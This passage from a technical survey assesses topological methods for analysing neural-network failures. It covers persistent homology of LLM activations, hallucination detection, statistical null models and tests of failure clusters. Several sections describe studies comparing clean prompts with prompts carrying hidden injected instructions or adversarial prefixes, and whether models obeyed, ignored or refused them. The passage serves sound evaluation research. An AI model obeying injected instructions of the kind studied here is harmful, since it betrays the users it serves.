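Persistent entropy adds little to this evidence, because its maximum rises with the number of bars. Fay and colleagues list entropies and loop counts for 15 combinations of model and layer, and in all 15 the group with more loops has the higher entropy. Rescaling each cloud to the same average distance between points before computing the barcodes would help separate shape from spread.

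The texts themselves may also explain part of the difference. Attacked prompts contain an extra instruction taken from one of several safety benchmarks, so they may be more varied. A fairer comparison set would contain prompts with harmless extra instructions of similar length and variety.

The attacked group includes prompts whose hidden instruction the model refused or ignored, so it is not a failure set. Fay and colleagues separate prompts by outcome only with another measure, the *local dispersion ratio*. They subtract a baseline activation from each prompt's activation, find the 30 nearest neighbours of the result and apply PCA to them. If λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … are the variances along the principal components, the ratio is (λ₂ + λ₃ + …)/λ₁. For example, variances of 4, 2, 1 and 1 give a ratio of 1, while variances of 6, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.33 because more of the variation lies in one direction.

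In early layers, clean prompts had a higher ratio than attacked ones. Around layer 16, the order often reversed for attacked prompts whose hidden instruction the model obeyed or ignored, while prompts it refused usually had a lower ratio than clean ones. The measure therefore seems to track refusal rather than failure, because the order often reversed both when the model failed by obeying the instruction and when it succeeded by ignoring it. The researchers also chose 30 neighbours because that number gave the largest difference between clean and attacked prompts, so they probably overestimated the difference. To compare failures with successes directly, they could use the same outcome labels to compute barcodes for the prompts the model obeyed and for those it refused or ignored.

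### Following the same prompts through fine-tuning

Differences in content are not a problem if both sides of a comparison use the same prompts. In *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology*, Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues (2026) followed 750 fixed prompts through the fine-tuning of four language models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They trained each model separately for helpfulness, for harmlessness and for a mixture of both.

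The prompts were of three types, and each point cloud contained 250 prompts. The researchers drew 64 overlapping subsamples of 160 prompts from each cloud and averaged the subsamples' 41-number summaries. They treated each average as one observation, because treating the subsamples as independent greatly exaggerated the statistical significance.

The researchers measured how fast the shape changed by computing the 2-Wasserstein distance between the H1 barcodes of successive saved versions of a model. Most of the change came early. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and training goal, a significantly larger share of the change fell in the first third of training than when the researchers shuffled the order of the saved versions.

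A control with random data showed that some of the statistics are uninformative on their own. A Gaussian cloud with the same number of points and dimensions had about 238 loops, none of them meaningful. Its H0 entropy was about 5.07, close to the values for the fine-tuned models. This is also about the maximum possible, since a subsample of 160 points has 159 finite H0 bars and ln 159 ≈ 5.07. The Gaussian bars were therefore nearly equal in length, as expected in many dimensions, and an entropy close to the maximum is not evidence of structure. For this reason, Malhotra and colleagues rely on how the whole set of statistics changes over time.

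They also tracked three simple quantities: the movement of the cloud's centre, its total variance and the mean distance between its points. All three showed the early burst of change. In the 1-billion-parameter Gemma model, the movement of the centre and the change in variance had returned to their baselines by about step 35, while the H1 barcode was still changing. Only this longer-lasting change remained after the controls.

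The tail may come from each point shifting slightly in its own direction, rather than from a change in overall shape. Such shifts largely cancel out in the centre and the variance, but they add up in a Wasserstein distance over hundreds of short loops. The average distance each prompt's activation moved would be a more demanding control.

There is less evidence that the training goals lead to different shapes. At the end of training, a few H1 statistics in Gemma differed by one to two standard deviations between goals, but the researchers had only one full run per goal. They repeated the early phase three times for three of the models and detected no difference between the goals in that phase (p-values between 0.92 and 0.998).

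Shape can also change while the rate of failure stays the same. The three models without earlier instruction training refused only 2–3% of harmful prompts throughout fine-tuning, although their barcodes changed considerably. Testers therefore can't assume that a change in the barcode means a change in the model's failures.

### Unfamiliar images

Datta and colleagues applied the two-sample design to image classifiers. They trained one ResNet18 network on the handwritten digits of MNIST and another on CIFAR-10. They took unfamiliar images from EMNIST, which extends MNIST to include letters, and from CIFAR-100. From each group they drew 50,000 random samples of up to 150 images and computed barcodes from the 512 activations in the second-to-last layer. The table gives 95% intervals for the mean length of the H0 bars in samples of 150.

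| Network trained on | Training images | Familiar test images | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.00–1.12 | 1.00–1.11 | 1.30–1.46 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.45–1.59 | 1.53–1.72 | 2.27–2.46 |

The intervals for unfamiliar images are clearly separate from the others. However, the intervals for the longest H0 bar overlap, and there is no clear difference in H1.

A set of images can have a longer average bar than another set but fewer clusters. Suppose 150 familiar images form ten tight clusters, with bars of length 0.9 within the clusters and nine gaps of 4 between them. The mean bar length is (140 × 0.9 + 9 × 4)/149 ≈ 1.09. If 150 unfamiliar images are scattered evenly in one diffuse cloud, with neighbours 1.4 apart, the mean is 1.4. The MNIST results are consistent with this example, because the longest bar was typically longer for the training images than for the unfamiliar ones.

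For CIFAR-10, familiar test images had slightly longer bars than training images, possibly because the classifier made more errors on the test images. Datta and colleagues did not separate correct from incorrect predictions, but doing so would be easy. A classifier with 95% accuracy makes about 500 errors on the 10,000 test images, which is enough for samples of 150.

### Errors on difficult tables

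*Topological Signatures of Context-Level Reliability in TabPFN* relates barcodes directly to error, but for whole data sets rather than groups of inputs. TabPFN is a pretrained model that reads the labelled rows of a table and predicts labels for new rows without further training. The researchers ran it on 180 artificial data sets based on six shapes, including a circle, a torus and a knot, at six levels of difficulty. Each data set had 400 labelled rows and 300 new ones. In each of TabPFN's 12 layers, they built a graph joining each new row's representation to its four nearest neighbours. They used zigzag persistence to follow components and loops from layer to layer.

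Across the 180 runs, the number of H0 bars had a rank correlation of 0.51 with the average gap between TabPFN's confidence and the true probability, and 0.25 with its error rate. In a larger study of a distorted circle, with 5,000 new rows and 45 runs, the correlation with the confidence gap was 0.92.

These correlations may mainly reflect how difficult the data is. The researchers made the tasks harder by adding noise, irrelevant columns and other distortions. In the circle study, the number of H0 bars had a correlation of 0.94 with the difficulty level. Noise could scatter the representations and also cause errors, without the scattering causing the errors. To learn whether the barcode helps predict errors, we would need to compare data sets of equal difficulty.

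The results for loops depended on the shape. The total length of the H1 bars rose with the error rate for two linked circles (a correlation of 0.83) but fell for the knot (−0.47). It also rose for a rolled-up sheet (0.43), which has no loops.

Even the direction of a difference can depend on the sample size. For the distorted circle, the total length of the long-lived loops rose with difficulty when there were 300 new rows (a correlation of 0.79) but fell when there were 2,500 (−0.77) or 5,000 (−0.87). The researchers explain that noise adds loops but also shortens them, and that the balance between the two effects changes as the points become denser. A tester should therefore use equal subsamples of failures and successes and repeat the comparison at several subsample sizes.

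### The shape of a single input

In all these comparisons, each point is an input or a row of a table. Researchers have also computed barcodes that describe how a network processes a single input, where the points are parts of the input or of the network.

| | Set-level barcode | Input-level barcode |
|---|---|---|
| Each point | One input | One token or neuron |
| What one barcode describes | A group of inputs | The processing of one input |
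| Long H0 bar | A wide gap between groups of inputs | A wide gap between groups of tokens or neurons |
| Can help to label a single input | Not by itself | Yes |

Fay and colleagues also used input-level barcodes. For each of 1,000 clean and 1,000 attacked prompts, they plotted every neuron as a point whose coordinates are its activations in two consecutive layers. In Mistral 7B, the total persistence of the loops was higher for clean prompts in the early layers and higher for attacked prompts in the deeper layers. In Phi-3-mini, it was higher for clean prompts throughout. The difference in Mistral 7B disappeared when the researchers shuffled the neurons, so it depends on how each neuron's activation changes from layer to layer.

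In Mistral 7B, the layers where this statistic varied most across all prompts also tended to be those where the two groups differed most (rank correlation 0.78). Fay and colleagues suggest using this variation to choose layers when there are no labels. But part of the correlation is automatic, because half of the prompts were attacked, and the variance of an equal mixture includes a quarter of the squared difference between the group means. If only 1% of the prompts were attacked, this term would be about 25 times smaller.

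Samaga, Gonzalez Arroyo and Dey (2026), in *HalluZig*, used input-level barcodes to study actual failures: responses that contain false or unsupported statements, known as hallucinations. Their method uses a language model's *attention weights*, which determine how much the model draws on each token when it processes another. It has four steps:

1. At each layer, average the weights over the layer's parallel attention units.
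2. Draw a graph with the tokens as vertices and the strongest weights as edges.
3. Connect the graphs of successive layers through their unions and compute zigzag persistence. Each H1 bar then shows the range of layers over which a loop exists.
4. Summarise the diagram and train a classifier to predict whether the response contains a hallucination.

The table compares the results with the best attention-based alternative that the researchers tested on the same model. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

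| Responses | Model that supplied the attention weights | AUC with persistence images | AUC of the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia-style passages (FAVA) | Llama 3 8B | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| Summaries (RAGTruth) | Llama 2 7B | 0.73 | 0.54 |
| Answers to TruthfulQA | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| Answers to NQ-Open | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.73 | 0.75 |

Samaga and colleagues report the best of several runs, so typical results are probably somewhat lower. At a setting that wrongly flagged 5% of the accurate FAVA passages, the method caught 46% of the passages with hallucinations. Barcodes computed separately for each layer did worse than zigzag persistence, which suggests changes between layers carry useful information.

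The diagrams must partly reflect the text itself, so they don't necessarily show how the failing model went wrong. For the summaries, the AUC was 0.73 with weights from the model that wrote them, and 0.73 and 0.74 with weights from two other models that only read them. The diagrams may be picking up the length of the text. A longer summary has more tokens that can form loops and more chances to include an unsupported statement, and one such statement was enough to count the whole summary as a hallucination. Comparing the method with a classifier that uses only length would test this.

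*The Shape of Vulnerability* (Tsai, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026), a student workshop paper from the language-processing conference ACL, also computed barcodes from attention weights. It compared prompts with and without an adversarial prefix in six small models, with 20 to 50 samples per condition. The attacked prompts had shorter-lived loops, whereas Fay and colleagues found longer-lived ones. Tsai and colleagues also describe their result as topological compression, but a loop among the tokens of one prompt has no direct connection with a loop among thousands of prompts, so the two results neither support nor contradict each other.

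Adding a prefix also adds tokens, and the extra tokens alone can change the barcode. Five of the six models, including BERT, are designed to represent text rather than carry out instructions. The outputs printed in the paper are illustrations, not actual responses. The study therefore provides evidence about how unusual prefixes change attention, but not about how failures differ from successes.

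### Grouping failures by their diagrams

Input-level diagrams could also help sort failures. A tester would compute one diagram per failure, measure the distance between every pair of diagrams and cluster the failures by those distances. Two failures would be close if the network's processing of them had a similar shape, even if their subjects had nothing in common.

Suppose a language model gives three false answers, and zigzag persistence finds the following loops.

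| Answer | Subject | Layers over which each loop exists |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chemistry | 3 to 9, 5 to 6 |
| 2 | History | 3 to 8 |
| 3 | Chemistry | 4 to 5, 10 to 11, 20 to 21 |

Between answers 1 and 2, matching the two long bars adds 1 and the leftover short bar adds 0.5, so the 1-Wasserstein distance is 1.5. The distance is 5 between answers 1 and 3, and 4 between answers 2 and 3. Grouping by diagram puts answers 1 and 2 together because both have a loop that lasts for several layers, while answer 3 has only brief loops. Grouping by subject would instead put the two chemistry answers together.

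The tester could also use these distances to build a Vietoris–Rips complex in which every point is a diagram. Its H0 barcode would show how well separated the groups are. Computing each distance requires an optimal matching, so comparing persistence images instead would be faster.

Input length could easily distort the groups, since longer inputs tend to have more bars and every unmatched bar adds to a Wasserstein distance. Comparing only failures of similar length would reduce the problem. Diagrams of successful inputs matched to the failures would help show whether the groups reflect types of input rather than types of failure. Even if a group contains only failures, they may have several causes, because a diagram does not record which tokens formed a loop.

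None of the three studies with input-level barcodes clustered them. Tsai and colleagues measured bottleneck distances between prompts' diagrams with and without a prefix, and found that some prompts' diagrams changed more than others in every model. Fay and colleagues compared averages for clean and attacked prompts. Samaga and colleagues trained a classifier to separate hallucinations from accurate responses. Their code is public, and people labelled the hallucinations in two of their data sets, so a tester could start by clustering the diagrams of those hallucinations.

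## Testing whether a cluster is real and has one cause

A failure cluster may be an accident of sampling. Even if it would reappear in a new sample, its members may fail for several different reasons. Statistics can show whether the cluster is likely to reappear, but we need experiments to find out whether it has one cause.

### What the stability theorem guarantees

Two samples from the same failure region rarely give identical barcodes. The *stability theorem* limits how much the barcodes can differ. It uses the *Hausdorff distance* H(X, Y) between two point clouds, which is the smallest h such that every point in either cloud lies within h of a point in the other. For Vietoris–Rips diagrams whose thresholds are distances between points:

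bottleneck distance ≤ 2 × H(X, Y)

If the threshold is instead the radius of a ball around each point, the constant is 1.

If rounding errors move each embedding by at most 0.1, the births and deaths of matched bars differ by at most 0.2 between the barcodes computed with and without the errors. Every bar longer than 0.4 in one barcode therefore has a counterpart in the other.

The theorem gives little protection against a single distant failure, because the Hausdorff distance depends on the worst-placed point, however many others there are. Adding a failure 50 units from all the others raises the bound to 100 and adds an H0 bar of length 50 to the barcode. A point that bridges two clusters can distort the barcode as badly. Adding (3, 0) to the six-point example gives a Hausdorff distance of 2 and a bound of 4, enough to allow the loss of the longest finite bar described earlier. The same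 could happen with 10,000 failures if one of them lay halfway between two clusters.

### Confidence bands for a diagram

Fasy, Lecci and colleagues (2013), in *Confidence sets for persistence diagrams*, use the stability theorem to estimate how far a sample's diagram may be from that of the whole region it came from. One of their methods works by subsampling:

1. Draw many small subsamples from the failures.
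2. Measure the Hausdorff distance from each subsample to the full set.
3. Find the value q that only 5% of these distances exceed.
4. Take 2q as an upper limit on the Hausdorff distance between the full set and the failure region.

When thresholds are measured as distances between points, births and deaths may be wrong by up to 4q. A bar of length 8q or less could therefore be noise, so analysts draw a band along the diagonal of the diagram and ignore the points inside it. If q = 0.5, only bars longer than 4 count as significant.

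This method is conservative and cannot confirm rare failure modes. Suppose each subsample contains 100 of 1,000 failures. A cluster with fewer than 29 members is then absent from more than 5% of the subsamples, so q is at least the distance from the cluster to the nearest other failure. That distance is also the length of the cluster's H0 bar, so the significance threshold is at least eight times the bar's length and the bar cannot be significant. A single distant failure also widens the band for every other bar, because it is absent from 90% of the subsamples.

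The theory assumes many independent draws from a smooth, closed surface or its higher-dimensional equivalent, with no stray points and no areas where the density approaches zero. Failures found by perturbing a few seed inputs are not independent. *Optimal rates of convergence for persistence diagrams in Topological Data Analysis* (2013) gives an explicit formula for a confidence region, but the formula requires two often unknown constants that describe how densely the data fill the space they occupy.

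For data with outliers, Fasy and colleagues estimate the density of the points throughout the space and compute the superlevel persistence of that density, so that clusters appear as peaks. A few distant or bridging failures add little density and barely change the result. To find the band using the *bootstrap*, the analyst draws n failures with replacement from the original n, estimates the density again and records the largest difference from the original estimate anywhere in the space. After many repetitions, c is the value that only 5% of the differences exceed, and a peak is significant if its persistence is greater than 2c. Suppose two peaks with heights of 0.30 and 0.22 meet at a density of 0.05. The lower peak has a persistence of 0.22 − 0.05 = 0.17, so it is significant if c = 0.06, which makes 2c = 0.12.

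This approach needs few dimensions. The error in the density estimate shrinks roughly as 1/√(nhᴰ), where n is the number of failures, h is the smoothing width and D is the number of dimensions. If h = 0.5, keeping nhᴰ the same when going from 2 dimensions to 20 would take about 262,000 times as many failures. A tester can reduce the number of dimensions first, but the band does not account for clusters that the reduction created or merged.

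### What random data would produce

Another approach compares the bars with those of random data. In *On the Universality of Random Persistence Diagrams*, Bobrowski and Skraba (2022) conjecture that, for loops and voids, random point clouds of very different kinds produce the same distribution of bars after a suitable rescaling. They measure persistence by the ratio π = death/birth. For Vietoris–Rips complexes, they compute ℓ = ln ln π + B for each bar, choosing B so that the average ℓ is −0.577. In random data, ℓ then approximately follows the left-skewed Gumbel distribution, in which the probability that ℓ is at least x is exp(−eˣ).

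The resulting p-value simplifies to π⁻ᶜ, where c = 0.561/G and G is the geometric mean of ln π over all the bars. Suppose a failure set has 500 loops and G = 0.05, so c ≈ 11.2. A loop that lasts from 1 to 1.5 has a p-value of about 0.01, but about five of 500 random loops would have a ratio of death to birth at least that large. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the significance level by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/500 = 0.0001 here. A loop born at 1 would have to last until about 2.27 to meet this threshold.

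The evidence for the conjecture comes from experiments with 10,000 to a million points, mostly in two to five dimensions. The formula fitted uniform, normal and heavy-tailed samples, as well as natural images and recorded speech. *Universal topological statistics on triangulated singular spaces* (2026) has since extended a universality theorem from Euclidean space to spaces built from simplices. Bobrowski and Skraba found two exceptions to the formula, slightly disturbed grids and a random process whose points repel one another. In both, the points are too evenly spaced to form dense groups. Removing near-duplicates from a failure set also evens out its spacing, so the formula may be unreliable afterwards. The experiments also used far more points, and mostly far fewer dimensions, than a set of a few hundred failures in a high-dimensional embedding.

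The formula doesn't apply to clusters, because every H0 bar is born at 0 and so has an infinite death-to-birth ratio. *Cluster-Persistence for Weighted Graphs* (Bobrowski and Skraba, 2023) gives clusters later births by ignoring each point until it belongs to a component of at least k points. With k = 2, the six-point example has a single finite bar. The pair {E, F} is born at 0.5 and the square at 1. They merge at 4, and the square dies because it is younger. An isolated failure never produces a bar, however distant it is. A bridge between clusters still shortens the bar, since adding (3, 0) makes the square die at 2 instead of 4.

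To test whether clusters are real, a tester can run the whole analysis on random data that has no groups. *A Null Model for Assessing Mapper-Based Subtype Claims* (Topaz, 2026) shows that the choice of random data matters. Mapper divides even a single elongated cloud of points into groups with different averages, because points at opposite ends differ. Topaz therefore draws the random data from a Gaussian distribution with the same variances and correlations as the real data, and repeats every step from computing distances to forming groups. The test statistic is the largest difference in average feature values between any two groups.

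Topaz applied the test to four data sets in which earlier studies had used Mapper to identify subtypes: breast cancers, votes in the US Congress, basketball players and brain tumours. Two results looked significant at first, but only because of outlying groups. Without those outliers, none of the four data sets differed significantly from the random data. The subtypes may still exist, but the groups Mapper found are not good evidence for them. Of the 13 Mapper analyses in Topaz's survey, only those from one earlier study had used any null model for the graph, and that model did not account for correlations.

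Shuffling the group memberships would be a poor substitute for generating new data. Groups that an algorithm formed by location have different averages by construction, while shuffled groups all have nearly the same average. Topaz proves that a test based on shuffling rejects the null hypothesis in any large enough sample, even when there is only one population.

The same design works for an H0 barcode. The tester draws many Gaussian samples with the failures' covariance, repeats any dimension reduction on each sample, and records the widest gap between deaths. One distant failure could produce the widest gap in the real data, so it makes sense to ignore very small components. A skewed or heavy-tailed cloud with no clusters could also give a significant result, because a Gaussian is neither skewed nor heavy-tailed.

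A tester who looks only at the longest bar does not need to correct for the number of bars. *Tracking Temporal Evolution of Topological Features in Image Data* (2025) does this for images, comparing the most persistent feature with those found after randomly permuting the pixels.

### Shuffling failure labels

To find out whether failures differ in shape from successes, a tester can shuffle the labels "failure" and "success". This is legitimate because the labels come from the network's outputs and not from a clustering algorithm. The test has five steps:

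1. Choose a statistic in advance, such as the difference in mean H0 death between failures and successes.
2. Compute it for the real labels.
3. Shuffle the labels among inputs of the same class and source. If there are 40 failures and 40 successes among cat photographs from one camera, give the label "failure" to 40 of those 80 at random.
4. Compute both barcodes and the statistic again.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times, and count the shuffles that give a statistic at least as extreme as the real one.

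If 12 of 999 shuffles give a result at least as extreme as the real labelling does, then p = (12 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.013. Adding 1 to the top and bottom counts the real labelling as one of the possible labellings, so 999 shuffles can never give a p-value below 0.001.

Shuffling the failure and success labels within each class and source keeps the mix of classes and sources in each group fixed, which matters for the same reasons as matching the comparison set. For inputs from a search, the source is the seed. If all the inputs from one class and source are failures, or all are successes, shuffling doesn't change their labels, so they add nothing to the test.

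Two subsamples of 300 from the same 1,000 failures share 90 inputs on average, so a test cannot treat them as independent. Averaging over the subsamples, as Malhotra and colleagues did, and shuffling the inputs before drawing new subsamples solves this problem. *Hypothesis Testing for Topological Data Analysis* (2013) describes a similar test that shuffles whole diagrams between two groups. Its p-values are valid if all the diagrams come from one distribution under the null hypothesis, but diagrams from overlapping subsamples resemble one another.

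A tester who tries many settings will find some significant results by chance. Five layers, four distances and 41 statistics make 820 tests, of which about 41 would have p-values below 0.05 even if failures and successes had the same shape. With a Bonferroni correction, each test would need a p-value below about 0.00006, which takes at least 16,399 shuffles. It is usually better to put all the statistics on a common scale, record the most extreme of the 820 in each shuffle, and compare the most extreme value from the unshuffled data with these. The tester could also use half of the inputs to choose the layer and statistic, then run the test on the other half.

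The tester can use the same shuffles to test simpler measures, such as the mean distance between pairs of inputs, the mean distance to the nearest neighbour and the total variance. If the mean pairwise distance separates failures from successes as clearly as the barcode does, the barcode adds little. The tester can then rescale both groups to the same mean pairwise distance and repeat the test to see whether any difference in shape remains.

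Classifiers often fail near the boundaries between classes, so failures usually occupy different parts of the embedding from successes, and a small p-value is unsurprising. The test does not show how many clusters there are or what caused them.

### Finding a suspected cause

Before testing for a cause, the tester needs a hypothesis about what the failures in a cluster have in common. *Explainable Mapper* (Yan, Sevastjanova and colleagues, 2025) uses the language model GPT-4o to propose and check such explanations for Mapper graphs of word embeddings. An explanation agent can summarise what the sentences in a node share, compare two nodes, or describe how the language changes along a path.

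A verification agent then checks how stable the explanation is. It writes five variations of each sentence by rephrasing it or changing one token, while keeping the word whose embedding is under study. It selects one of the five that still falls within the same node. The language model explains the new sentences, and the similarity between this explanation and the original gives a consistency score.

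Yan and colleagues tried this on BERT, an older language model they had trained to classify prepositions. In a middle layer, the word "as" formed two components. The agents said one contained comparisons, such as "twice as much", and the other contained roles, such as "as a nurse". In the last layer, an explanation of how possessive pronouns changed along a path scored 0.83 for consistency.

In the most useful case for failure analysis, the language model's explanation of the difference between two nodes turned out to be wrong. Both nodes contained sentences with the word "until", and the model suggested that they differed in whether the sentences gave precise times. The researchers had the model generate 13 sentences that gradually changed an example from one node into one from the other. The embedding switched nodes between sentences 8 and 9, but sentences on both sides of the switch gave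 precise times. The position of "until" in the sentence changed at that point instead.

A high consistency score would not have exposed this error, because the variations have to stay in the same node and so tend to keep whatever the original sentences had in common, including features unrelated to the grouping. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that a stable explanation may still be incorrect. They studied embeddings in general, not failures. For a failure cluster, the tester would need to change the suspected feature and see whether the network still fails.

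Hypotheses can also come from named concepts. CAFD, the method by Abbasishahkoo and colleagues for choosing which images to label, uses CLIP, a model that places images and text in one embedding space. It finds the ten concepts closest to each image and computes a *concept failure ratio* for each concept:

training images with the concept that the network gets wrong / all training images with the concept

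If 800 training images contain snow and the network misclassifies 120 of them, the ratio for snow is 0.15. Another factor could explain this association. If most of the snowy images show wolves, and the network confuses wolves with dogs in any weather, removing the snow would not correct the errors. A tester can compare snowy and snowless images of the same class before concluding that snow causes the errors.

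### Predicting new failures

A failure cluster with a real cause should predict new failures. The tester marks out a region around the cluster, collects new inputs inside it, and compares their error rate with that of matched inputs elsewhere. If the network fails on 24 of 60 new inputs in the region and only 3 of 60 outside it, the cluster is probably not an accident. The network's confidence may predict the failures just as well, so the matched inputs should include some with confidence as low as that of the inputs in the region.

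CAFD predicts a risk for each image using a logistic regression trained on the network's outputs, the labels of nearby training images and the failure ratios of the image's ten concepts. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues chose the images with the highest predicted risk and counted how many different fault clusters, found with HDBSCAN, those images covered. The table shows the results when the tester can label only 1% of the test images.

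| Images | Number labelled | Clusters reached by CAFD | Clusters reached by the best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 75 | 68 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 78 | 68 |
| ImageNet | 500 | about 405 | about 380 |

The gains of 22%, 31% and 21% are shares of the alternative's shortfall from a perfect score. On CIFAR-10, for example, the alternative fell 32 clusters short, and CAFD reduced that shortfall by 7. CAFD also came first at every larger budget tested. The concept ratios and the nearby labels were the most influential features in an analysis of the regression's coefficients. However, the published comparison does not include a version of CAFD without concepts, so it is unclear how much of the gain the concepts provide. The test also assumes that each cluster is one fault, so it cannot provide evidence for that assumption.

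### How *TopoMap* relates clusters to injected faults

*TopoMap*, from September 2025, tests clusters against faults that the researchers had introduced. It groups all the inputs in a data set, not just the failures, without using the network under test. It doesn't use persistent homology. The "Topographical" in its name refers to a map of the input space, and it uses a minimum spanning tree of the cluster centres only to draw that map.

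The researchers tried several ways of reducing the inputs to fewer dimensions, including PCA, UMAP and t-SNE, together with four clustering algorithms. To compare the combinations, they trained a separate neural network to predict each input's cluster from the raw data. They measured how accurately this network distinguished each pair of clusters, correcting for differences in cluster size. They chose the combination whose least accurately separated pair had the highest accuracy.

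Another test measured whether people could see the differences between clusters. Eighty participants looked at 15 examples from each of two clusters and then sorted new images into the two. With handwritten digits, they were right 67% of the time on average, while the network was right 92% of the time and guessing would give 50%. With CIFAR-10 photographs, they were right 62% of the time and the network 86%. Pairs of clusters that were harder for the network also tended to be harder for people, with a correlation of 0.74 for digits. The correlation for photographs was only 0.35 and not quite significant (p = 0.057).

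To link the clusters to faults, the researchers used *mutation analysis*. A *mutant* is a network trained with a deliberate fault, such as wrong labels, missing data or a poor learning rate. They trained each mutant and the original network 20 times. A set of test inputs *kills* a mutant if the mutant and the original differ significantly in performance on that set and the difference is not small. The researchers ranked the clusters by the proportion of their inputs that the mutant got wrong more often than the original did, then added clusters in that order until the combined set killed the mutant. They then measured how often a random selection of the same size killed it.

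The table gives the increase in the probability of killing a mutant, in percentage points. "Non-killable" mutants are those the full test set does not kill.

| Data | Clusters | Silhouette | Accuracy on the worst pair | Gain, killable mutants | Gain, non-killable mutants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 90 | 0.07 | 94% | 58 | 89 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 40 | 0.02 | 92% | 26 | 72 |
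| Voices of five speakers | 40 | 0.38 | 44% | 51 | 66 |
| News articles | 138 | −0.09 | 68% | 59 | 61 |
| Road images for steering | 9 | 0.38 | 99% | 12 | 0 |
| Eye images for gaze direction | 27 | 0.12 | 92% | 1 | 80 |
| Average | | | | 35 | 61 |

For killable mutants, the chosen clusters contained about 9% of the test inputs on average, and random selections of the same size killed the mutant 65% of the time. The clusters always killed it, but only because the researchers kept adding clusters until they did.

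The comparison also favours *TopoMap* because the researchers ranked the clusters by how badly the mutant did on them, while the random selections used no such information. A fairer control would divide the inputs into random groups of the same sizes and rank those groups in the same way. The problem is more serious for non-killable mutants, some of which may be no worse than the original. Such a mutant would still do worse on some inputs by chance, and a selection with many of those inputs could produce a significant difference. The study describes no separate training runs to confirm that the chosen clusters still killed the mutant.

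Many of the clusters also have no clear gaps between them. Silhouettes of 0.07 and 0.02 mean that a typical input is almost as close to a neighbouring cluster as to its own. A neural network can learn to tell such clusters apart because K-means separates them with flat boundaries. K-means would draw these boundaries even through a uniform cloud of points. An H0 barcode would probably not show these clusters.

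The clusters also do not each correspond to one fault. For handwritten digits, one cluster was among those selected for 67% of the killable mutants, although the faults ranged from wrong labels to changes in the training settings. That cluster may contain difficult digits that almost any damage to the network affects. *TopoMap* provides some evidence that failures concentrate in certain regions, but little evidence that those regions correspond to particular causes.

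### Changing the suspected feature

An intervention gives more direct evidence of a cause. Suppose a cluster contains 60 misclassified photographs, and the tester suspects that darkness caused the errors. The tester brightens the photographs, runs the network on them again, and also runs two controls.

| Change to the 60 failures | Now correct |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Colours shifted by a similar amount | 9 |
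| Brightness raised | 45 |

The colour shift is a necessary control because almost any change can correct an input that the model only narrowly gets wrong. Rerunning inputs unchanged matters most for language models that choose their words partly at random. If such a model fails on certain prompts half the time, about half of those recorded failures will disappear when the tester runs the prompts again.

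The tester should also darken photographs that the network gets right. If many of them then fail, and few fail after a colour shift, darkness is probably a cause and not just a common feature of the cluster. But an edit can change more than one thing. Raising the brightness may also make edges easier to see, so a simulator or new photographs would provide better evidence.

The 15 photographs that still fail may have another cause. If they lie close together in the embedding, the tester may need to split the cluster. If brightening also corrects most of the failures in another cluster, the two clusters probably belong to one failure mode.

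### Repairing one cluster at a time

A repair aimed at one cluster should help that cluster more than others. Aghababaeyan and colleagues tested this in their retraining experiments but did not control for the effect of retraining itself. Suppose a tester retrains a network in three ways and gets these results on failures left out of the training data.

| Data added before retraining | Corrected in the target cluster | Corrected in other clusters |
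|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 15% |
| Random failures, same number and classes | 35% | 35% |
| Failures from the target cluster | 70% | 30% |

Retraining alone corrects 15% of the target cluster, and adding any failures of the same classes corrects another 20%. Only the remaining 35 percentage points depend on having chosen that cluster. The tester should repeat each version several times, because results vary between training runs.

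A targeted gain can also occur when an algorithm has split one failure mode into two clusters. To check for this, the tester can retrain on each cluster in turn. If training on cluster A corrects nearly as many failures in cluster B as training on B does, and vice versa, there is little reason to count the clusters separately.

Some repairs say little about causes. The correction layer in *Fibres of Failure*, for example, works whenever errors are predictable, whatever caused them.

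### What to disclose

A published analysis of failure topology should state:

- the failure criterion, where the inputs came from, and how the analyst handled duplicates and seeds;
- how the comparison set matches the failures in number, class and source;
- the embedding, layer, distance, scaling and any dimension reduction;
- the filtration, the convention for its thresholds and the value at which the computation stopped;
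- every layer, distance, statistic and setting tried, including those that showed nothing;
- the null model or shuffling scheme, the number of repetitions and any correction for multiple tests;
- the results of simpler measures on the same data;
- the size and members of each cluster, the number of failures left out, and whether the clusters survive changes in settings;
- the evidence from new failures, interventions and repairs, with controls, for any cluster described as a failure mode.
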